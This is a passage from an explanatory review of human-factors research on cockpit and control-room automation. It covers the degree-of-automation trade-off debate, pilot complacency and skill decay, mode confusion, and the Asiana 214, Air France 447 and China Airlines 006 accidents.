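| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit is much better supported than the harm. If the degree of automation made no difference, chance would produce an average of +0.51 or higher about once in 2,000 times, but an average of −0.34 or lower for performance after a breakdown about once in 32 times. These odds count only results in the predicted direction. Counting effects in either direction would double them, to about 6 per cent for performance after a breakdown and 10 per cent for situation awareness, and researchers usually want less than 5 per cent. Of the nine experiments with a breakdown, five found worse performance with more automation, three found practically no relation and one found an improvement.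 Workload was even less consistent, falling in six experiments, rising in two and showing no relation in four.

Ranking also discards the size of each effect. An experiment in which more automation doubled the time people took to recover counts the same as one in which it added a second, if both differences were significant. A small experiment that narrowly missed significance counts as showing no effect, so the averages may understate the harm. The averages also don't measure how much worse people perform after a breakdown, which a designer would need to know to weigh the harm against the benefit.

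The most influential finding came from six experiments that compared systems that analyse a situation with systems that choose what to do about it. Across these experiments, the researchers reported an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable once a machine chooses the action, because choosing for oneself helps maintain situation awareness. They recommended that people keep some part in both choosing and carrying out actions where breakdowns are a serious concern.

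However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is an average of two scores, −0.82 and −1.00. Both experiments came from the same research group in Berlin, and neither used professional operators. The icing experiment, which is the best aviation evidence of harm, is among the six but counts only towards the figure for routine performance, because its aid gave wrong information and did not break down.

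In one of the two tests, Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until a part such as a valve failed. The student then had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. Some students worked unaided, while others had an aid that gave a diagnosis, an aid that also listed the necessary actions, or an aid that carried out the actions once the student had approved them.

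All three aids improved performance and reduced workload. When the aid broke down, only the students who had used the most automated one had trouble working by hand. The difficulty thus appeared when the machine began to carry out the actions, one step beyond the boundary the meta-analysis had identified. Wrong diagnoses misled students regardless of the degree of automation, which also does not fit the lumberjack effect.

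Other laboratory results are mixed. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on military command decisions, whose results agreed with those of the icing experiment. Wrong advice made decisions less accurate than unaided ones, especially when the aid recommended a single best option. Lorenz and others studied how people managed faults after their automated aid broke down. People whose aid had acted by itself unless they vetoed it did better than those whose aid had only recommended actions. They had also spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. The two groups worked under different time pressure, so the degree of automation may not explain the difference.

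Most of the people in these experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning listed the four of the 18 experiments that used anyone else. Two used military personnel, whose jobs matched the task only partly or not at all. One used air traffic controllers, and the fourth was the icing experiment with commercial pilots. Of these four, only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and its score in the meta-analysis was zero. The average of −0.34 is therefore no evidence that professionals doing their own jobs show the effect.

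### The nuclear simulator and the dispute over it

Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with a 2002 experiment that a research project at Halden in Norway had run for other purposes. Eight licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and behaviour of a whole nuclear power plant. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through a task step by step. In each scenario, a valve in the pressure-relief system stuck open, and the crew had to notice the fault and close another valve to block the leak.

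The degree of automation had no significant effect on the crews' response time, performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. However, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) acknowledged in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that the operators' own ratings agreed with the prediction. Operators reported more difficulty working with the more automated versions and felt more out of the loop.

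Two other experiments in the same presentation also did not show the predicted harm. In one, on a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after a failure. Most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone. In the other, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with its failures. The researchers identified 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop and reviewed them with process experts, but concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

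They also doubted that anyone can measure the degree of automation in a real control room. When they tried to calculate it for six scenarios from records of how many automatic devices were active and for how long, they could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios by changing the formula. The FAA's advice against rigid levels of automation in the cockpit reflects the same difficulty.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues responded in 2020 with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected mainly that a valve in the plant had failed, not the procedure system. Because the system kept working, the crews never had to do without it or resist bad advice from it. An aid that helps with faults and does not itself fail might well improve the crew's response.

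*Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection* reports a parallel result in aviation, from a NASA test of displays that warn pilots how close an iced aircraft is to its limits. Twenty-nine pilots flew an approach and a missed approach with a simulated icing failure, and those with the warnings had fewer hazardous upsets. The nuclear result may therefore apply to emergencies in which part of the aircraft fails and the automation keeps working, and reveal little about failures of the automation. However, the stuck valve also kept the procedure system from moving to its next step, which could be classified as an automation failure.

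Wickens and colleagues raised four other objections. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference. The experimenters measured situation awareness by asking operators how important various readings were, which partly tests general knowledge. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Finally, Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' reports of being out of the loop deserved more weight.

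The objection about numbers concerns statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that exists. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion. They added comparable data from two more scenarios, which they calculated raised the power to 94 per cent, and again found no significant effect on response time or performance. This is a good answer, but power is calculated for an effect of a particular size, so they could still have missed a smaller one. Extra data from the same set-up also cannot show what happens when the procedure system itself fails.

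In 2024 critics made further objections. One accepted that the stuck valve was a realistic test, but pointed out that every crew met much the same fault in all four scenarios, so it would hardly have surprised them after the first. The awareness questions came at the end, when the operators might already have worked out what had happened. The critics also argued that a few null results cannot refute the lumberjack effect, because it concerns probabilities. They cited a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation. In 58 per cent of them, the crew had been out of the loop or had poor situation awareness.

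The Halden researchers replied that the crews had clearly not learned the answer in advance. Some found the blocking valve, some tried less useful approaches and some never solved the problem, and all of them had to deal with other faults at the same time. The researchers had also randomised the order of the conditions. They argued that the lumberjack effect is a universal prediction, so its supporters must either demonstrate it in realistic work or narrow the claim. Their argument is stronger on this point, because a general rule for designers needs evidence from the people who will use the designs. Accident records cannot supply that evidence because they leave out the emergencies that ended well.

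### How far trained crews show the effect

For trained crews, the best-supported harm comes from wrong advice. The icing experiment had only nine pilots in each group, but they were commercial pilots dealing with a problem from their own work, and the experiment on command decisions gave a similar result. It is less certain that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong diagnoses, because Manzey and colleagues found no such difference among their students. In all these experiments, people could have checked the advice against other evidence, and the results may not apply to automation that acts by itself.

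There is much less evidence that trained crews cope worse after a breakdown if the automation had been doing more of the work. In the experiment with 20 air traffic controllers, a conflict-detection aid improved performance when it worked. When it failed, the controllers tended to do worse than without it, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Bainbridge's argument about fading skill is a reason to expect the effect, but professionals may have enough practice and knowledge to offset it.

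The design of these experiments may also hide the effect. Researchers usually stage several failures in one session, but people often miss the first failure of a reliable system and detect later ones better. An airline pilot may go years without seeing a particular system fail. To imitate this, an experimenter would have to let the automation work for a long time and then make it fail once, which yields only one result from each crew.

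Such an experiment would need many crews. If 10 per cent of crews mishandled the failure after using less automation and 30 per cent did so after using more, a researcher would need about 60 crews in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The icing experiment had nine pilots in each group, and the original nuclear experiment had eight crews in all. Experiments of that size can reveal large effects, but they could easily miss a difference that would matter greatly to an airline.

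## How reliable automation changes pilots' attention and skills

Years of flying with reliable automation affect airline pilots before anything fails. Pilots may stop checking the automation closely, lose skills it has made unnecessary, and have gaps in their understanding of it that ordinary flights never exposed.

### Watching a system that works

Researchers call it complacency when people check a system too little because it has been working well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this idea by having 40 people fly a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it caught stayed constant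 for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. When participants only had to monitor the routine, however, they detected failures very well whether or not its reliability varied. Boredom alone therefore can't explain the result. People with several tasks seem to have shifted their attention to the ones that needed it, which is sensible until the neglected task also needs attention. The finding is relevant to pilots because they nearly always have other tasks besides monitoring automation.

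The experiment also casts some doubt on Wiener and Curry's prediction that a very unreliable autopilot would keep its crew alert. People monitored a consistently unreliable automated routine less well than one whose reliability kept changing. Two hours on a personal computer is very different from an airline career, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, reports that both experts and novices show complacency and that simple practice does not overcome it.

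Airline pilots' minds wander more when the automation has control. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and asked them roughly every two minutes what kind of thing they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time when the autopilot was flying, 12 per cent when they steered by hand with the flight director to follow, and 7 per cent when they steered by hand without it. While things went well, pilots whose minds wandered more did not stray measurably more from their assigned course, altitude or speed.

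A person can also look at the right display and retain little of it. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris, who devised the five-step scale of automation, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from coded rules, and then made the program fail. Poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control people had kept while the program worked was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. When a program provides the route, people only have to decide whether it is acceptable, instead of weighing distances and obstacles to choose one themselves.

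The measured harm was slower decisions, which matter little in cruise with hours of fuel left but a great deal on final approach. The finding may not always hold, since awareness rose with automation among nuclear operators at Halden.

### Modes that change without a command

Even a pilot who is watching may misread what the automation is doing. Autopilots and autothrottles change mode when a pilot presses a button, but also by themselves when the aircraft meets some condition. For example, when a pilot selects a climb to 10,000 feet, the autopilot climbs in one mode and switches to another near 10,000 feet to level off. Pilots expect that change and rely on it. The dangerous changes are those that depend on a condition the pilot has forgotten or never knew about, or that are a side effect of something the pilot did for another reason.

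Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, called the result "automation surprise" in 1995. In their account, as summarised in *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of flight-deck research, the operator can't tell what the system is doing, why it is doing it, or why it has changed modes, and may then intervene wrongly. According to the review, the US incident-reporting system contains about 105 reports connected with automated flight decks from 1988 to 1995. These reports are evidence that the problem occurred, but because pilots file them voluntarily, they can't be used to work out how often.

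These mode changes are easy to miss because the aircraft may at first fly exactly as before, and the only sign may be a different word on the display. Pilots who have just pressed a button have a reason to look there, but nothing prompts them to look when the mode changes without their command.

Crews can also make mode errors when the mode has not changed. Endsley gives the Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992 as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 850 feet per minute, so the mistake would have made the aircraft descend almost four times as fast as intended.

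### Asiana flight 214

The Asiana crash at San Francisco involved a mode change that the crew missed and a misunderstanding of what the mode did. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes the sequence. The pilot flying was an A320 captain moving to the Boeing 777, with 33 hours on the type, according to AIN. The pilot monitoring had 3,200 hours on the 777 but was supervising a trainee captain for the first time.

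The aircraft joined the final approach about 14 nautical miles out, slightly above the normal three-degree path. The crew accepted air traffic control's instruction to keep 180 knots until five miles from the runway, managed the descent badly, and reached that point well above the path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change speed mode, which takes the aircraft to the altitude selected on the control panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the automation began a climb.

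The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. He then lowered the nose. The pilots now had to control the speed themselves, but they did not know it.

HOLD lets a pilot adjust the power briefly without disengaging the autothrottle. In older aircraft, according to NTSB investigator Roger Cox, the pilot had to disengage it first. With HOLD, the autothrottle detects that the pilot has moved the levers and stops controlling them. This gives priority to the pilot's decision, but it relies on the pilot knowing that by moving the levers he has taken over control of the speed.

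The NTSB found that this pilot misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle share control of speed in a flight level change descent, what happens when a pilot overrides the autothrottle during one, and how the autothrottle engages automatically. GBH's *NTSB* (2014) reports the argument that the crew reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land safely.

The other pilots had little chance of correcting him. He had not announced the mode when he selected it, although Asiana's procedures required him to, and the pilot monitoring was probably attending to the flaps. According to *Operational Factors*, an NTSB staff presentation, he selected the mode just before the pilot monitoring selected the next flap setting. Neither of them noticed the change to HOLD, nor did a third pilot observing from behind.

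The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. For visual approaches, Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors, which display steering cues, and then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have changed to its speed mode and held the approach speed of 137 knots. The crew followed the habit loosely, and the two were never off together, so the autothrottle did not respond to the loss of speed.

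At 500 feet the airspeed was on its target of 137 knots, which might have reassured anyone who glanced at it. But it had been falling rapidly, the engines were idling, and the aircraft, which needed to descend at about 700 feet per minute, was descending at about 1,200. At that rate it would reach the ground in 25 seconds. Asiana required crews to abandon the landing if the approach was not stable by this height. The crew noticed at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. It hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died.

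The aircraft had a low-speed alert designed to prevent stalls in cruise. But a crew near the ground with idling engines needs an earlier warning, because the engines take time to produce power and the aircraft is too low to gain speed by descending. The NTSB recommended work on alerts that take airspeed, altitude and engine response time into account.

The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the crew's mishandling of the descent, the unintended loss of speed control, poor monitoring and a late go-around. It listed the complexity of the automation, Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it, fatigue and poor supervision as contributing factors. Board members and staff disagreed about how much weight to give the design. According to AIN, board member Robert Sumwalt pointed out that an Asiana instructor knew of at least three other cases in which the 777's autothrottle had confused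 pilots, and that other airlines said crews did not understand HOLD well. Cox replied that Boeing's wide-body aircraft had used the same logic since the 767 entered service in the early 1980s.

Thirty years of service show that crews normally cope with the HOLD logic. But most flights never test it, because the engines are seldom at idle in HOLD on a short final approach while nobody is monitoring the speed. A hazard that needs several conditions at once can stay in a fleet for decades. Drawing on accidents in which automation performed as designed, Mumaw (2024) argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that designers should make the interface show the automation's current targets, what limits its ability to reach them, whether it is nearing a boundary and how to intervene. On flight 214, a pilot who read the word HOLD still had to remember that it meant the autothrottle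 was not controlling the speed.

### Which skills fade

The NTSB also concluded that with more manual flying in training, the pilot flying would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. Asiana's policy stressed full use of automation and did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. Many in aviation believe that hand flying keeps a pilot fit to take over, but Casner and colleagues found that this depends on which skill is involved.

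The 16 pilots were volunteers who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. They flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (a climb away from the runway) in a full-motion 747 simulator. A copilot working for the researchers carried out routine requests but gave no advice. The pilots first flew with different amounts of automation while the researchers counted significant deviations, such as straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed.

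The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. On the arrival, they strayed from the assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot, 11 of 48 when steering by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 with neither. These differences were not statistically significant, but a study of 16 pilots is too small to rule out a real difference. Pilots did worse on the missed approach without the flight director, making speed errors on 12 of 32 occasions, compared with 2 of 32 with it, according to the paper's table. The paper's text reverses the two conditions, probably by mistake, since flying without the flight director is harder. Casner and colleagues described the pilots as rusty, which understates an error rate of 38 per cent, even in the busiest phase.

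Next, the pilots had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons. All 16 had learned this in early training, and none had practised it since on airline flights.

| Navigation task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point for the missed approach | 7 of 16 |
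| Staying above the published minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published missed approach heading | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed all the navigation without an error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they made mistakes in tracking their own progress. Four of them read a descent off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight's progress is "flat-out intellectual work".

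The researchers then secretly disabled the alerting system and introduced three instrument faults. Pilots noticed something was wrong in all but one case. Still, when the altimeter on their own side lagged, 12 of 16 followed it more than 300 feet away from the assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. All five pilots who never visibly checked the other altimeters strayed. When the heading indicator was wrong, six flew off course.

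In the last fault, blocked sensors made every airspeed reading false. Fifteen of the 16 pilots slowed enough to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of an approaching stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

These results match an older experiment that Casner and colleagues took as their starting point. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures had not. Unlike the pilots in that experiment, airline pilots today are still flying, and could in principle maintain their thinking skills by following what the computer does. The 2014 data give this some support. Pilots whose thoughts wandered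 more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (correlation 0.76).

But the study had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without the automation, so it's unclear how much of the weakness the automation caused. The correlation between mind-wandering and weaker skill doesn't establish that years of inattention erode the skill, because pilots who find such work hard may let their minds wander more. The silent copilot and disabled alerts gave a fair picture of what one pilot could do unaided, but they removed help that a real crew would usually have.

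In an earlier study, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 active 747 pilots emergencies such as stalls and engine failures, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies came as they had in training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms. They knew the right responses, so the difficulty was recognising which emergency they were in. The study does not attribute this difficulty to automation, and pilots of older aircraft might have struggled too. Still, a pilot's record of passed drills is weak evidence of how they would handle an emergency that looks different.

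Other researchers have found a clear loss of hand-flying skill. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains on the Airbus A340 with 30 short-haul first officers on the smaller A320. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past month and the first officers 16.6. Late in a simulated night flight, the experimenters disabled the autopilot and flight director, and each pilot flew the approach by hand. Seven captains (26 per cent) and two first officers (7 per cent) went outside the limits for a pilot's licence test. With so few failures, chance alone would give the captains that large a share about one time in 20. The difference in overall accuracy is much less likely to be due to chance, as the captains' typical error was more than twice the first officers'.

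The captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. *Flying the Needles* (2016) partly separates these explanations, because its 126 randomly selected pilots included both captains and first officers from both kinds of fleet. Fleet type predicted accuracy best, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or the time since flight school. These results still don't isolate the effect of automation, since long-haul pilots make few landings whatever equipment they have.

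Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on all five. By contrast, Puentes's *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots* compares voluntary incident reports about unstable, hand-flown approaches in traditional and advanced cockpits and finds no significant difference. Voluntary reports are an imprecise measure of skill, so this is weak evidence against a loss of skill.

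Casner and Haslbeck disagree less than they appear to, because they used different standards and recruited pilots differently. Casner counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck used the stricter licensing limit of one dot. Casner's pilots volunteered, whereas Haslbeck's airline scheduled nearly all of its pilots to take part, because volunteers tend to be better fliers. Together, the studies suggest that a pilot out of practice can usually still land the aircraft by hand, though less precisely, and is more likely to fail at working out where the aircraft is or which instrument to trust.

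### What regulators have found and asked for

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), an update of a 1996 FAA study, examined these problems in actual operations. The working group included regulators, manufacturers, airlines, unions and researchers (Sarter and Woods among them). It reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 incident reports, and used records from 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers had sat in the cockpit.

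It found that pilots routinely handle malfunctions successfully, but that they sometimes rely too much on automation and hesitate to intervene, still confuse modes, and have weaknesses in flying by hand, especially just after taking over from the automation. Pilots were most vulnerable when a failure had no checklist or one that only partly applied. The group warned that its counts do not show how often such problems occur in airline flying, because it had selected events that involved managing the flight path. The findings therefore confirm that the problems seen in the laboratory also occur in service, but they don't show how much those problems add to the risk of an emergency.

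The group recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise manual flying, cover it directly in training and checks, and state in their policies when it is appropriate. It also recommended immediate improvements in training on automation modes and, in the longer term, fewer and simpler modes with clearer feedback. Earlier in 2013, the FAA had issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to improve manual flying, according to *An Intelligent Evaluation Algorithm for Pilot Flight Training Ability*. FAA alerts and circulars also tell pilots to stay mentally engaged and keep checking whether the automation's output is reasonable, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, which proposes the same approach for surgeons. A working paper at ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, called on governments to identify and reduce dependency on automation. IATA's guidance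 recommends regular manual flying. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* connects this advice with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the crew had to take over manually at high altitude.

The 2016 German study suggests that recent flying keeps hand control accurate, but pilots may be choosing the wrong kind of practice. Of Casner's 16 pilots, 11 at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two ever switched off the flight director as well. Casner and colleagues thought that when pilots follow the flight director by hand, they probably do too little to maintain their skill at reading the instruments.

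Repeating familiar drills may do little for the thinking skills. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument indications in recurrent training did no better with the three faults than those who did not. Varied training looks more promising. In a small study, Landman (2018) trained 20 airline pilots, some with predictable scenarios and others with unpredictable and varied ones, and found that the varied training carried over better to an unexpected event in a simulator. None of these studies measured whether more practice prevents accidents.

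An airline that asks for more hand flying on passenger flights also gives up a little of the automation's benefit, in the hope that its pilots will cope better in an emergency. On the simulated arrival, Casner's pilots strayed from their assigned altitude once in 48 occasions with the autopilot and five times in 48 by hand. Simulator practice avoids this risk, but airlines limit it. Haslbeck's captains and first officers all had four simulator events a year, and the captains' last two had focused more on command decisions than on hand flying.

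## When automation reaches its limits and hands control back

In an emergency, the automation may disconnect by itself, often because something is already wrong, and the crew has to take over a task that has just become harder. When pilots switch off the autopilot for practice, by contrast, they can choose a quiet moment.

Automation hands control back when a condition it depends on no longer holds. An autopilot needs sensor readings that agree, a speed and attitude within set ranges, and enough control movement to fly the aircraft. When it lacks one of these, it may disconnect and sound an alarm. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the flight controls may also switch to a simpler control law that needs less information, so the aircraft responds differently to the same stick movement. The pilots must immediately steady the aircraft while working out what has failed, which instruments are still right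 and which procedure applies.

Most disconnections are planned and harmless. Unplanned ones are more dangerous because they tend to happen in bad conditions, such as storms, damaged systems or false readings.

### Control laws on the Airbus A330

The A330, a long-haul airliner, shows how a change of control law works. In normal law, pulling or pushing the stick commands a load factor, the g-force the pilots feel. If a pilot releases the stick, the aircraft roughly keeps its path. Envelope protection also limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so the aircraft cannot stall.

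| Control law | Stick forward or back | Stick sideways | Stall protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands load factor | Commands rate of roll | Computers prevent a stall |
| Alternate 2 | Commands load factor | Moves the control surfaces directly | Warning only |
| Direct | Moves the control surfaces directly | Moves the control surfaces directly | Warning only |

The computers need a reliable airspeed to stay in normal law. Three pitot probes supply three speed measurements, and the computers normally use the middle value. If one measurement strays too far from the other two, the computers discard it and average the rest. If the remaining two disagree too much, the computers reject both and switch to alternate 2 law. They also switch if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. The autopilot has a similar check and disconnects when it no longer has two valid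 sources.

This voting protects against one bad probe. It works less well against ice crystals in high cloud, which may clog all three probes at once. The heaters usually clear the ice in a minute or two, but until then the computers can detect only that the speeds are wrong.

### Air France flight 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. At about 2:00 UTC the captain left the cockpit for a planned rest, and two copilots took over. The pilot flying had 807 hours on the type, and the pilot monitoring had 4,479. As they entered a band of tropical storms, they turned slightly left and slowed a little.

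At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The speed shown on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the controls changed to alternate law. The aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right within two seconds. The pilot flying said he had the controls, moved the stick left and pulled it back. A stall warning sounded briefly.

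At 2:10:16 the pilot monitoring said they had lost the speeds, then read out the change of control law. His colleague was making roll inputs almost from stop to stop and had pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The climb rate peaked at about 7,000 feet per minute, which the aircraft could reach only by losing speed. It had been cruising at about 460 knots through the air, and, ignoring thrust and drag, a 3,000-foot climb would reduce that speed by about 80 knots.

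The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. By 2:10:36 the left display was correct again and showed 223 knots. The right display, in front of the pilot flying, stayed wrong for up to 61 seconds, partly because the pilot monitoring had switched it to another source just as the original one was about to recover.

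At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and again pulled the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16 degrees and then began to fall. Meanwhile the horizontal stabiliser, which trims the aircraft, moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there.

The captain returned at about 2:11:42. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up, and its angle of attack was above 40 degrees. The stall warning, which had sounded for 54 seconds, stopped within seconds of his return, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled.

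The stall warning stopped because the computers ignored the vanes that measure angle of attack when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. The vanes need enough airflow to give a good reading, so this rule prevents false alarms at low speed. In this stall, the steep angle of attack made the measured speeds fall below 60 knots. The warning came back when the pilot flying pushed the nose down, because the measured speeds rose, and stopped when he pulled the nose up. At least twice he responded to the warning by pulling up, but nobody can know whether he took the silence as a sign that he was doing the right thing.

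After the aircraft was fully stalled, its angle of attack never fell below 35 degrees. It hit the ocean at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

### What the automation, the crew and the training contributed

The computers correctly rejected the speed readings, but the aircraft did little to help the crew understand why. The ECAM screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, the autothrust and some protections, but did not show that the measured speeds disagreed. One line gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning, competing with other sounds the pilots had to hear.

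The automation also left the aircraft in a poor state for the pilots to take over. The autothrust had been reducing power to slow the aircraft a little, and when it disconnected it left the engines at 84 per cent of their reference fan speed, below the 95 per cent needed for level flight. The false speed data made the altitude shown on the right display drop by about 330 feet, which may have prompted the pilot flying to pull up.

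The flight director bars disappeared and then came back by themselves. By the time the continuous stall warning began, they were in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. French investigators thought the pilot flying had probably been drawn to this cue, but the recorder did not store the position of the bars, so they had to reconstruct what he saw.

The pilot flying made the strong nose-up inputs. Some reaction to the sudden roll and the apparent loss of altitude is understandable, but the investigators could not fully explain why he kept pulling back. He never told his colleague what he was trying to do. The pilot monitoring turned to the messages before the flight path was stable, and when he asked for a descent, he gave no target altitude or pitch angle. Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning in the 54 seconds it sounded or called for the unreliable airspeed procedure,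 in which the crew switches off the flight directors and sets a known pitch and thrust.

The pilots' training had not prepared them for this. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and knew how to respond. They had practised losing airspeed readings in a simulator, but at low altitude and without so many messages. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where there is much less room for error. In cruise, the stall warning sounds at an angle of attack only about 1.5 degrees above normal. A one-degree change in that angle corresponds to a speed change of about 25 knots in cruise, compared with 5 knots near the ground.

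The usual reliability of the stall protection may have misled the pilots. A pilot who has learned that an Airbus cannot stall has good reason to doubt a stall warning, unless he remembers that alternate law removes the protection. The pilot monitoring had read out the change of law, but the pilot flying may not have understood what it meant. Alternate law also removed a clue that the aircraft was slowing. In a conventional aircraft, pilots normally have to pull harder and harder to hold the nose up as speed falls. In an A330 in alternate law they don't, and with too little thrust the aircraft can slow to a stall with nobody touching the stick.

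Investigators compared 17 other cases in which crews had lost airspeed readings in similar conditions. Those crews survived the handover, although they seldom used the unreliable airspeed procedure and many thought the stall warning was wrong. Some had given priority to pitch and thrust. Many shared the misunderstandings of the Air France crew. The cases cannot show how often a crew would fail, because they include only crews who survived to report them.

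Blocked probes would also have troubled a less automated aircraft, so the automation did not create the emergency. But its design made the problem harder to diagnose, and long experience with it may have made the stall warning harder to believe. The pilot's inputs then turned a fault that would have cleared within about a minute into a stall. The stall warning later stopped, but this mattered less because the crew had already failed to respond to it for 54 seconds, and by then the aircraft may have been beyond recovery. Its silence probably did make the situation harder for the returning captain to understand.

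### Masking a growing problem

On flight 447, the automation stopped almost as soon as the airspeed readings went wrong. Automation can also compensate for a growing problem for minutes, which researchers call masking because it hides the problem until the automation cannot move the controls any further.

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco. When the automatic throttle added power, the right outer engine failed to respond, and it soon stopped producing thrust. The remaining engines pushed the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that control roll. It turned the control wheel left to hold the right wing up. This made the aircraft fly slightly sideways, which added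 drag and slowed it further. As it slowed, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further left.

The flight recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) shows how little of this appeared on the main instruments.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
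| 10:13:58 | near the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | near the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right |

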